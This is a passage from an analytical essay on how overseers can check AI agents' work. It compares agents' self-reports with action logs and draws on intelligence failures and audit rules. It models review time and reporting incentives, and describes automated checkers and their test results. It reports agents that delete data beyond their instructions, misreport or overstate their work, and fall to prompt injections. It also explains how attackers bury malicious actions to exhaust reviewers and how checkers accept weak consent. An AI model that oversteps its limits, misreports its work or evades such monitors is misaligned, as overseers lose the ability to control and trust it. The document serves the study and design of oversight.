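An overseer who reads only an agent's self-report has no independent way to check it, as with Curveball's testimony. The self-report also lacks a safeguard that existed at Tonkin, where the sailors who acted, the operators who listened to them and the analysts who interpreted the messages were different people, so someone could notice that the accounts didn't match. The same agent acts, observes the result and interprets it, so if it wrongly believes that a branch is abandoned, that belief can affect the deletion, the check afterwards and the report.

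The action log is closer to an intercept. North Vietnamese officers wrote their messages to get boats moved and fueled, and an order that misdescribed the job wouldn't have worked. Similarly, to delete a branch, an agent must identify it to the server, whatever it later tells the user. An overseer who doubts the agent's report can therefore look for the deletion in the log, as Hanyok looked for the attack in NSA's files.

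An intercepted message can be a deliberate deception, and an agent that expects someone to read its log could likewise choose commands that look harmless. Many commands are also as hard to interpret as a message about military operations. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file specifies, so an overseer who sees the command without that file is in much the same position as an official who saw one Magic message and then had to hand it back.

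Some of the log also consists of other people's claims, which may be false. When an agent reads a supplier's false claim that a product is certified, the log accurately records the false claim. Reading the log more carefully won't help, just as reading more of Curveball's reports wouldn't have helped. The overseer has to check with the certifying body, much as Jason Lemkin had to try Replit's rollback for himself.

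Overseers of agents can usually inspect the files, rerun a test or question the agent the same day, whereas the CIA spent years asking to see Curveball. Inspecting the files or rerunning a test usually gives better evidence than questioning the agent, because the agent's answers are more testimony.

### Remedies, and whether they worked

After the Iraq failure, President Bush accepted nearly all of the WMD Commission's 74 recommendations. Congress had already created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies, and in 2007 that office issued two directives on written analysis. One requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from judgment and consider alternatives. The other requires them to cite the reports behind an assessment. There is little public evidence on whether these rules made estimates more accurate. This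 is hard to test because nobody can produce the same estimate with and without the rules, and the truth about a foreign government may stay hidden for decades.

The 2002 estimate is useful evidence in itself, because it already contained early versions of most of these remedies:

- **Source descriptions.** The estimate described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. The WMD Commission thought readers should have learned that no American agency had direct access to him and that his handlers were having serious trouble with him. Those facts would have been more useful than a one-word verdict.

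- **Stated confidence.** A box in the estimate listed the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. They had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. A confidence level passes on the analyst's own opinion of the evidence, so it can't correct an analyst who is wrong about the evidence. Stating it may even make the mistake more persuasive.

- **Recorded dissent.** The Air Force, which had the most expertise on drones, objected in a footnote that Iraq's were probably for reconnaissance, and the evidence supported it. Analysts at the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they had agreed with the Air Force, but neither agency joined the footnote. A State Department analyst blamed the rush. When a similar judgment appeared in another estimate a month later, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army did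 join the dissent. The footnote gave careful readers a reason to doubt the claim, but it did nothing for the public, who never saw it.

- **Access to the underlying material.** This has the strongest evidence behind it. In October 2002, the United States obtained documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The CIA didn't examine them closely for months and went on repeating the claim. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. They contained misspellings and forged signatures, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

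The Senate investigation tested access to raw reports on a larger scale. Its staff compared the estimate with the intelligence behind it and tried to set aside what people had learned since the war. They found most of the major key judgments overstated the evidence or had no support in it. They already knew how the search for weapons was going, which must have made the weaknesses easier to see. They also took a year and received more than 30,000 pages in response to their follow-up requests alone. No president could have done that before making a decision, and few overseers could review an agent's actions as thoroughly.

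Even direct access doesn't help if the reader disregards the evidence. CIA analysts had an independent record of a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly took. It contradicted his account, but they continued to rely on him.

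## How should limited reading time be divided?

The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent a year comparing one estimate with the intelligence behind it, but someone overseeing an AI agent may have an hour. If the agent has taken 200 actions, the overseer can read some of them closely, read a summary of them all, or split the hour between the two. The best choice depends mostly on how often the summary reveals harm and on who picks the actions to read closely.

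### Two hundred actions in an hour

The numbers in this example are invented. An overseer has 60 minutes to review 200 actions, a few of them harmful. A raw action takes one minute to read, and the overseer recognizes a harmful one 70% of the time. The agent's one-line summary of an action takes six seconds to read. If the action was harmful, the summary reveals this with probability q, and the overseer then recognizes the harm 80% of the time. If the summary doesn't reveal the harm, the overseer can't detect it from the summary.

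An overseer who reads only raw actions gets through 60 of the 200, or 30%. The chance of catching any particular harmful action is 0.30 × 0.70, or 21%.

Reading all 200 summary lines takes 20 minutes and catches 0.8q of the harmful actions, where q is the share the summary reveals. An hour of reading raw actions catches 21%. Reading the summary catches the same share in a third of the time if q is about 0.26.

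The overseer could spend the other 40 minutes reading 40 raw actions chosen at random. This catches 0.20 × 0.70, or 14%, of the harm by itself. A harmful action now escapes only if the overseer misses it both ways:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.8q) × (1 − 0.14)

When q is 0.5, the catch rate is 48%. When q is zero, it is 14%.

If a filter the agent can't influence picks the 40 actions, and 90% of the harmful ones are among them, raw reading catches 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, of the harmful actions. That figure replaces the 14% in the formula.

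| What the overseer reads | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 random raw actions | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| All 200 summary lines | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| All the lines and 40 random raw actions | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| All the lines and 40 raw actions picked by the filter | 63% | 78% | 93% |

If the summaries are worthless, an overseer who spends 20 minutes on them catches 14% instead of 21%. But reading the summaries plus 40 random actions is better than spending the full hour on raw actions once q exceeds about 0.10. With the filter, the overseer loses even less if the summaries are worthless, since the 20 minutes would otherwise go to actions that are nearly all harmless.

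The overseer doesn't know q, which depends on what went wrong. An agent that oversteps its instructions and openly reports the deletion has a q close to 1. An agent that mistakes a colleague's branch for an old one has a much lower q, and an attacker who controls the report can reduce q to zero. Measured rates of unfaithful reports don't measure q, because a report can contain a false claim about something trivial, or hide a harmful action without making any false claim. An overseer worried about deception should plan for the q = 0 column, where only reading the raw actions catches anything.

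The 70% is probably too high. In Anthropic's study, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, an hour of raw reading would catch 4% of the harm, and the q = 0 figure with the filter would be 12% instead of 63%.

The example also leaves out false alarms. If the overseer wrongly suspects 5% of the harmless lines, they have about ten extra actions to look up. At a minute each, those lookups leave 30 minutes for the random sample, which lowers the 48% to 46%.

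### When both checks miss the same thing

Multiplying the two chances of a miss is valid only if the checks fail independently. A random sample meets part of this condition because it is as likely to include a harmful action that the summary hid as one that the summary revealed. A filter might catch one kind more often than the other. The 78% falls to 75% if the filter does worst on the actions that the summary hides, and rises to 81% if it does best on them. The difference is small in both cases because the filter still finds 90% of the harm overall.

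A bigger problem is that the summary can bias the overseer's judgment. Someone who has just read "Deleted old branches" may see the delete command as routine. One-sided explanations had a similar effect in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If a reassuring line halved the overseer's chance of recognizing harm in the raw action, the filter's 63% would drop to about 32%. Reading the 40 raw actions before the summary should avoid most of this bias.

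The calculation also treats each harm as a single action, but some harms are visible only when two actions are read together, such as writing a script and running it 30 steps later. A random sample of 40 includes both actions in a given pair only about 4% of the time. A filter or summary that connects the two would help more than reading more actions at random.

### When attention runs out

So far we have assumed that the overseer reads the sixtieth action as carefully as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, until reliability reaches 20%. An automatic filter scores the risk of 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer.

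For a reviewer who tires after 25 actions, the best threshold sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. For a reviewer who tires after 50, those rates fell to 22% with the best threshold and 39% with full review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't test it on people, so the results depend on reviewers tiring in this way.

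Suppose the overseer in the hour-long example declines similarly, recognizing 70% of harmful actions among the first 20 raw actions they read, then losing two percentage points with each further action, down to 10%. Reading 60 random actions then catches 13% of the harm instead of 21%, and the last 20 minutes add only about 1.5 percentage points.

If the overseer reads only the 40 actions the filter picked, the catch rate is 54%. If the overseer also reads 20 random actions from the rest, taking all 60 in the order they happened, the rate falls to 41%. The extra actions are nearly all harmless, and they use up the overseer's attention before some of the dangerous ones come up. Reading the filter's choices first would avoid the loss. An overseer can do that in a review afterwards, but at an approval gate the actions come in the order the agent proposes them.

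An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a filter that sent 88% of routine actions to a person let the attack succeed 40% of the time with 50 filler actions. A filter that sent 26% kept the attacker's success rate at zero until there were about 100 filler actions. Beyond that, the reviewer tired under this filter too, so the attacker needed more filler actions but could still succeed.

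Organizations can also slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the system should add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. An organization that did this could replace the invented 70% with its own figure and see when in the day that figure starts to fall.

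Choosing what to check doesn't always help as much as the filter in the example did. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a method that uses incoming human answers to learn which tasks most need more. The method matched the accuracy of spreading checks evenly with up to 22.7% fewer human answers on artificial data, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks. The study estimated averages, where no single missed answer could do much damage. Targeting should help more when a few actions carry nearly all the danger, if the filter can find them.

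### Can a summary contain more than the log?

One argument for raw logs comes from information theory. Call what the agent did A, the log L, and a summary that someone writes using only the log S. The *data-processing inequality* is

I(S; A) ≤ I(L; A)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose exactly one of the 200 actions was harmful, each is equally likely to be the one, and the log identifies it. The log then supplies about 7.6 bits of information, enough to answer between seven and eight yes-or-no questions. A summary that reveals only which quarter of the session the action was in supplies two bits. No amount of good writing can bring a summary above 7.6. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can make data easier to use, but can't "create information out of thin air."

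A second model has the same limit as the agent. Checking the server's record of who last worked on a branch avoids this limit, because the record is new evidence.

But the inequality describes a reader with unlimited time and skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the original text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is nearly useless until somebody decrypts it. They therefore measure information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that a particular reader can use:

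I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, the reader can achieve when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V includes every possible method, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is limited, processing X can increase the information the reader gets.

An overseer who has an hour and reads only the first 60 of an agent's 200 raw actions will miss a harmful one at number 143. The full log contains at least as much information as any summary of it, but a summary line reading "deletes a colleague's unmerged branch" will probably be more useful to this overseer.

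The order of the material can matter too. In classical information theory, two facts supply the same total information in either order. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this fails for observers with limited computing power, and point out that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. They discuss training data rather than people reading logs, but the same reasoning suggests that sorting a log by risk could help an overseer even if its content stays the same.

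The inequality also applies only to summaries made entirely from the log. The agent may have information that isn't in the log, such as why it judged the branches to be old. If it discloses that information honestly, its report could contain something that no reader could recover from the log.

### Reports from someone who wants a different outcome

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic economic analysis of how much one person can learn from another who knows more but wants something slightly different. It proves that the informed party, the *sender*, in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges can be narrower when the two parties' interests are closer.

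Their standard example fits an agent reporting on its own work. Suppose the agent knows how good the work is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to give an accurate rating, while the agent wants a rating that is higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants. The agent can write anything in its report, and the overseer can't check it.

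Let b be 0.1. If the overseer believed exact scores, the agent would add 0.1 to every one. But the agent can be credible if it uses only two words, "poor" for work below 0.3 and "good" for everything else. The overseer then rates poor work at 0.15 and good work at 0.65, the middle of each range. An agent whose work is worth exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the work is worth less than 0.3, the agent does better by calling it "poor", because 0.15 is closer than 0.65 to the rating it wants.

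In general, the boundary between the two words is at t, where the agent is indifferent between a rating of t/2 and one of (1 + t)/2. The rating it wants, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b

At b = 1/4, the boundary reaches zero and no work counts as poor. At that value or above, the overseer can learn nothing from the report. Smaller values of b allow finer reports, and the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) allow a third category when b is below 1/12 and a fourth when it is below 1/24. Asking such an agent for a score out of 100 will not give the overseer any more information than these categories do.

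The result depends on the strong assumptions that the sender knows the truth, has its own goal, and chooses its words to serve that goal. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, adds that neither side can commit in advance, the sender to a way of reporting or the receiver to a way of responding. Sending a message also doesn't itself change either side's payoff, and the receiver knows which way the sender leans. The theory doesn't cover an agent that honestly mistakes a colleague's branch for an old one, because that agent doesn't know the truth. No one has measured b for a real agent, so an overseer couldn't test whether an agent's misalignment reaches 1/4.

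Language models don't seem to play this game as the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the true value, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for a message. The models typically reported the true value plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true value, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing.

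Telling the models to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. But when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory allowed, the reasoning models often worked out the right ones (in 20% to 99% of messages). These models could report strategically but didn't without that hint. Overseers shouldn't count on agents behaving the same way, because overseers rarely know an agent's bias, and a model trained on rewards for impressive reports might learn to be vaguer.

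An overseer with an action log is also in a better position than the theory assumes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one where people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A log moves the agent's report closer to the second case, at least for facts the log records. The overseer can easily expose a false claim to have run the tests, so omissions become the main concern.

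Even a small penalty for lying may change how informative an agent's summaries are. In the equilibrium that *Truth and Deception* (2026) studies, the sender's reports convey nothing if lying carries no penalty, but a small penalty makes them fully informative. The sender in that model also dislikes leaving people with false beliefs, which may not be true of an agent, so the result doesn't automatically apply to agents.

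A second informed sender could also help. Wolitzky shows that two senders who report separately can both have reason to tell the truth if the receiver can respond to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. For example, an overseer might stop the job whenever two agents' accounts conflict. This works only if neither agent would rather have the job stopped, and it wouldn't expose a mistake that both agents made.

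### Why checking some reports can keep the rest honest

A sender who knows that somebody may check has more reason to be honest. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a business whose investor can learn its true earnings only by paying for an audit. Under a fixed rule, the business repays a set amount, and the investor audits it whenever it reports earning too little to pay. Townsend showed that auditing only a random selection of those bad reports can be better for both sides, because it costs less and the business still reports honestly if it would lose enough when an audit exposes a false report. His real-world examples were bank inspections and tax audits.

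A simplified version shows how the penalty and the audit rate trade off. Suppose a false report gains the sender G if nobody catches it and costs P if somebody does. With a probability p of being caught, lying doesn't pay if

p ≥ G / (G + P)

If an overseer checks one action in five and never makes a mistake, the penalty must be at least four times the gain. The overseer in the earlier example recognizes only 70% of the harm, so p is 0.14 and the penalty must be about six times the gain.

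It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. An overseer can take away its permissions, and a developer can train the next version against the misreports that audits find. Neither will deter an agent that doesn't foresee the consequence or doesn't know its report is wrong. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that a tax authority should also reward people it audits and finds truthful. A developer could copy this in training by rewarding an agent when an audit confirms that it reported a failure accurately.

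Audits can expose misreporting even if they don't deter it. In the example, the random 40-action audit has a 14% chance of catching each harmful action. If the agent's summaries conceal ten harmful actions, the audit misses all ten about 22% of the time. If they conceal 20, it misses all of them about 5% of the time or less. Catching one is enough to justify reading the rest of the log.

Rarer problems take more random checks to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at AI companies understand the work their systems produce. If 5% of the items would fail, 14 random audits give about an even chance of finding at least one failure, 45 give a 90% chance, and 90 give a 99% chance, assuming the auditor recognizes every failure. One clean sample of ten shows very little, so an overseer who reads ten random actions per session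 should add up the results over many sessions.

Random audits are also easy to abandon. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that once the report arrives, a costly audit may no longer be worthwhile, and outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is following a random policy. An overseer who planned to read 40 actions may skip them when the summary looks fine. A program could reduce this temptation by drawing the sample and withholding the finished work until the overseer has judged each sampled action.

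### One irreversible act

An audit after the fact can't restore a deleted database. The threat of one may not prevent the deletion either, because an attacker who gets everything they want from one action doesn't care whether the agent loses its permissions the next day. Checking a sample of actions before they run wouldn't solve this, since an overseer who checks one action in five and recognizes 70% of the harmful ones they check would still let a single harmful action through 86% of the time.

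Every irreversible action therefore needs a check before it runs. This takes little time. At the rate Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, one call in 310, 200 actions would contain fewer than one irreversible action on average. Even if their patterns missed four out of five such actions, the overseer would need only about three minutes of the hour to check them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly assigns irreversible or high-impact actions to a person and lets automated rules handle those that are low-risk and reversible.

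### How accountants check a company's claims

Financial auditors have the same problem on a larger scale. A company's managers prepare the accounts, know far more about the company than the auditor does, and want the results to look good. The auditor can't read every invoice. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies, and its standard *AS 1105* covers what counts as evidence.

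An auditor can't verify an important claim in a company's accounts just by asking its staff. The auditor can inspect a document, write directly to a customer or bank, redo a calculation, or independently repeat a procedure. Jason Lemkin used the last method when he ran Replit's rollback after the agent told him it wouldn't work.

The PCAOB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, or when it is an original document rather than a copy. By these standards, an overseer should prefer the server's list of deleted branches to the agent's description of it. More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so further messages from the same agent do little to support its report.

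Auditors do use records that the company produces, but they must test whether those records are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. Overseers can similarly ask whether an agent could have edited its action log. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, a newer rule covers electronic information that the company received from others and passed on to the auditor (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must understand where the information came from, then check whether the company changed it or test the controls over how the company handles it. An agent could also change the text of a web page it quotes in its report, and the overseer can open the page to compare.

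The rules also distinguish between claims that something happened and claims that nothing is missing. An auditor can test whether a reported sale happened by starting from the accounts and looking for the invoice, but testing whether the accounts are complete has to start from the invoices and check that each appears in the accounts. An overseer looking for omissions likewise has to start from actions in the log and look for them in the report.

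PCAOB allows three ways of choosing what to test, and each has a counterpart in the review of an agent's work:

| Method | When auditors use it | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test every item | A few large items, a serious risk that other methods don't cover, or a test that a computer can run on everything | Read every irreversible action |
| Pick particular items | Items that look suspicious, unusual or especially risky | Read the 40 actions that the filter chose |
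| Take a sample | To learn about the whole group | Read random actions to estimate how often the agent misreports |

Auditors may not project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. If an overseer finds four harmful actions in a random sample of 40 from a session of 200, a reasonable estimate is that the session contained about 20. If a filter chose the 40, those four could be the only harmful actions in the session. The overseer also can't learn from the filter's choices what the filter systematically misses.

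An overseer who wants both benefits has to split the time. Suppose the filter can't rank the 40 actions it picks, so the harm is spread evenly among them. When q is zero, reading 30 of those and 10 random others would catch about 49% of the harm, compared with 63% for reading all 40. That is a lot to lose for ten random readings in a single session. It makes more sense to read a few random actions from each session and pool the results, or to take the random sample from low-stakes work, where missing something does less harm.

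When two pieces of evidence conflict, an auditor must resolve the conflict and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. Likewise, an overseer who finds that the agent never ran the tests it reported running should doubt its other claims, including ones that seemed fine earlier.

Professionals with legal duties and trained staff still skip necessary checks. In the PCAOB's 2021 and 2022 inspections of audit firms, 17% of the deficiencies involved too little testing of whether data from the audited company or elsewhere was accurate and complete, or of the controls over that data.

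## Can a second model read the log instead?

A model can read every action in a long log, and in Anthropic's study the automatic check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session ran. A second model can do three jobs for an overseer: block or allow an action before it runs, compare the agent's report with the log, or pick out decisions for a person to verify. In the first job, the model decides in the overseer's place. The overseer still judges the decisions picked out in the third, but the model chooses which ones the overseer looks at.

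### How Anthropic's checker decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Most actions never reach it. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account, the software automatically allows file searches and other tools that can't change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. The second model judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Users can approve some commands in advance, but auto mode ignores rules that would let any code run, such as one that allows every Python script.

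The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and the tool results. In the branch example, the checker would see the request to "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches or any claim by the agent that they were old.

The checker first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", it gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer is final. The software tells a blocked agent the reason and asks it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and escalates to the user.

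Anthropic measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions the checker blocks, and the false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

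The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through, to 17%. That is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The checker also appears to defer to explicit permission. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much agents' defenses leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's message included the instruction to make it. So the checker may offer little protection to users who ask for something dangerous without realizing it.

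### Why the checker doesn't read the agent's account

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. It removes tool results because attackers usually plant their instructions there.

When the checker also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When the checker received only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

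This is unusually direct evidence on whether an overseer benefits from the agent's account, but it isn't strong. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and the set of overeager actions is small. Anthropic also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so long tool results could have caused the decline even if the messages did no harm.

Under this design, the checker sometimes can't tell where an agent got its information. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this because the checker can often judge an action without knowing what led to it. For example, sending a file of passwords to an outside website is wrong regardless of what the agent had just read.

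By August 2026, Anthropic had given the checker some of the missing context. Before the agent sends code to a server, the checker's input includes whether the destination is public or private. Before the agent runs a Git command that could discard unsaved work, the input includes what the command would discard. Both are facts about the project that don't depend on the agent's description of it.

The extra context seems to have helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by adding context, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

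### Commands that hide what they do

A checker that reads only the commands has the same problem as a person who sees `npm test` but not the script it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool.

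Without a checker, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's checker on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Claude model, so the product's rate may differ. But a better model couldn't have told the twins apart by the command alone.

They then replaced the checker with a system called Caper, which runs the command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to keep the result. A program records what the command did and writes a short list of the effects, and a model compares the list with the user's request. In one case, the list showed that a deployment tool had replaced the contents of a source file with the comment "removed". The model blocked the command, the software restored the file, and the agent deployed the project another way.

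With the same agent and the same checking model, only 6.9% of the dangerous tasks now ended in harm, and the system blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. When the checking model instead had to predict a command's effects from the command and the files it referred to, the system prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The model needed the record of what had happened to recognize that a command was safe.

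The list of effects is an independent summary written by a program. In a separate set of tasks, the full technical record of a command had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, compared with less than one kilobyte for the list. The program could omit most of the record because the researchers had decided in advance what mattered, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the network and reads of stored passwords.

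The rest of the conversation added little once the model had this list. One of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm when the model saw only the command and its effects, compared with eight when it also saw the full dialogue. This fits Anthropic's finding that more context can make a checker worse. However, none of the users in these tasks had asked for the harmful effect, so the dialogue contained no permission for it.

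Caper can't rehearse a command's effects on other computers. It cuts off the network while the command runs because it couldn't undo those effects. If a command tried to delete branches on a shared server, Caper would record a failed attempt to connect, without showing whose branches the command would have deleted.

### What Codex's reviewer sees

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. When an action needs to go beyond those limits, a feature called Auto-review can send the approval request to a second model instead of the user.

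According to the *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could read the list of branches before judging the deletion, which Anthropic's checker can't do. But it would also read the agent's claim that the branches are old and anything an attacker had planted in the tool results.

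Anthropic's comparison suggests that this is the worse choice, but Anthropic tested only its own checker. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests, which don't compare different inputs. In those tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. OpenAI generated these cases artificially, whereas Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from real sessions, so the 90.3% doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's checker, which stopped 83%.

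In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. It did not review the sandboxed actions, so it couldn't have caught harm that the sandbox allowed, such as a bad change to the project.

In one outside test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on both products. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on. Against Claude models, 0.09% succeeded with no checks and none succeeded in auto mode, so the Claude result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the effect of Anthropic's checker. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

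### Checking a report against the log

An overseer can also let the agent work and have a second model check its report afterwards. Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to do this. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each claim with the records that precede the report, and return a verdict with supporting evidence. Its instructions cover the four kinds of error the researchers had found, such as overstated success. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

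The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and people had found 484 of the claims unfaithful. These counts follow from the published rates:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims caught) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
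| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The macro-F1 score averages two scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims, each of which combines precision and recall. The plain request's score looks high because most claims were faithful and easy to get right. An overseer who relied on the plain request would miss four in ten unfaithful claims.

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code showed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the model with the plain request found no clear problem. But FaithDetector sometimes required too much evidence. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a particular file, which the installation normally does, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

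Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share the detector's errors. The detector also starts from the claims in the report, so it doesn't check for omissions.

In another study, a model did badly at a similar task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether actions in the log supported agents' claims. On a sample of 99 claims, the model found 67% supported and a human coder found 36%. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected. Its agreement with the human coder was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

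The two studies differed in more than the model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sent the model only claims that simple rules couldn't match to an action, so its cases were probably harder. Their human coder also rejected any claim the log didn't support, whereas Yang and colleagues set aside claims that the records couldn't settle. Still, the results show that an overseer can't assume a model will judge claims strictly. Someone has to test it against human labels first, as both studies did.

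### Picking out decisions for a person

An agent's report can be accurate even when the agent made a choice that its user would reject. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find such choices. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something. The model sees only what happened before the objection, and must name the decision that most needs the user's confirmation and cite one or two pieces of evidence from the session. In one example, the agent's cleanup step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

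Sun and colleagues also designed a program that prepares the log for the model. Using fixed rules and no model of its own, it puts each user request together with the actions and responses that followed. It then groups these by task and marks which task is current. Each item keeps a reference to its place in the original log. Because the program only rearranges the record, it can't add mistaken or inflated judgments of the agent's work.

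Eight models read both versions of the log. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 51% of the sessions with the original log and 56% with the grouped log. Their average score for naming the right decision rose from 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1. The gains were larger in another part of the benchmark, where the models had to find code that no longer did what its documentation said. The average score for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56. All eight models were older than GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and colleagues used, so newer models may do better.

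Grouping the log doesn't solve the main problem. The researchers examined three of the models' failures on the 100 sessions, about 57 failures per model. In every one, the model had all the evidence and still missed the decision or didn't fully explain it. Some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study similarly produced evidence of a defect and didn't recognize it.

All 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising, so they couldn't reveal false alarms. For that, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 of them with 50 sessions that needed no attention:

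| Model | Sessions correctly flagged (original → grouped log) | Sessions wrongly flagged (original → grouped log) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

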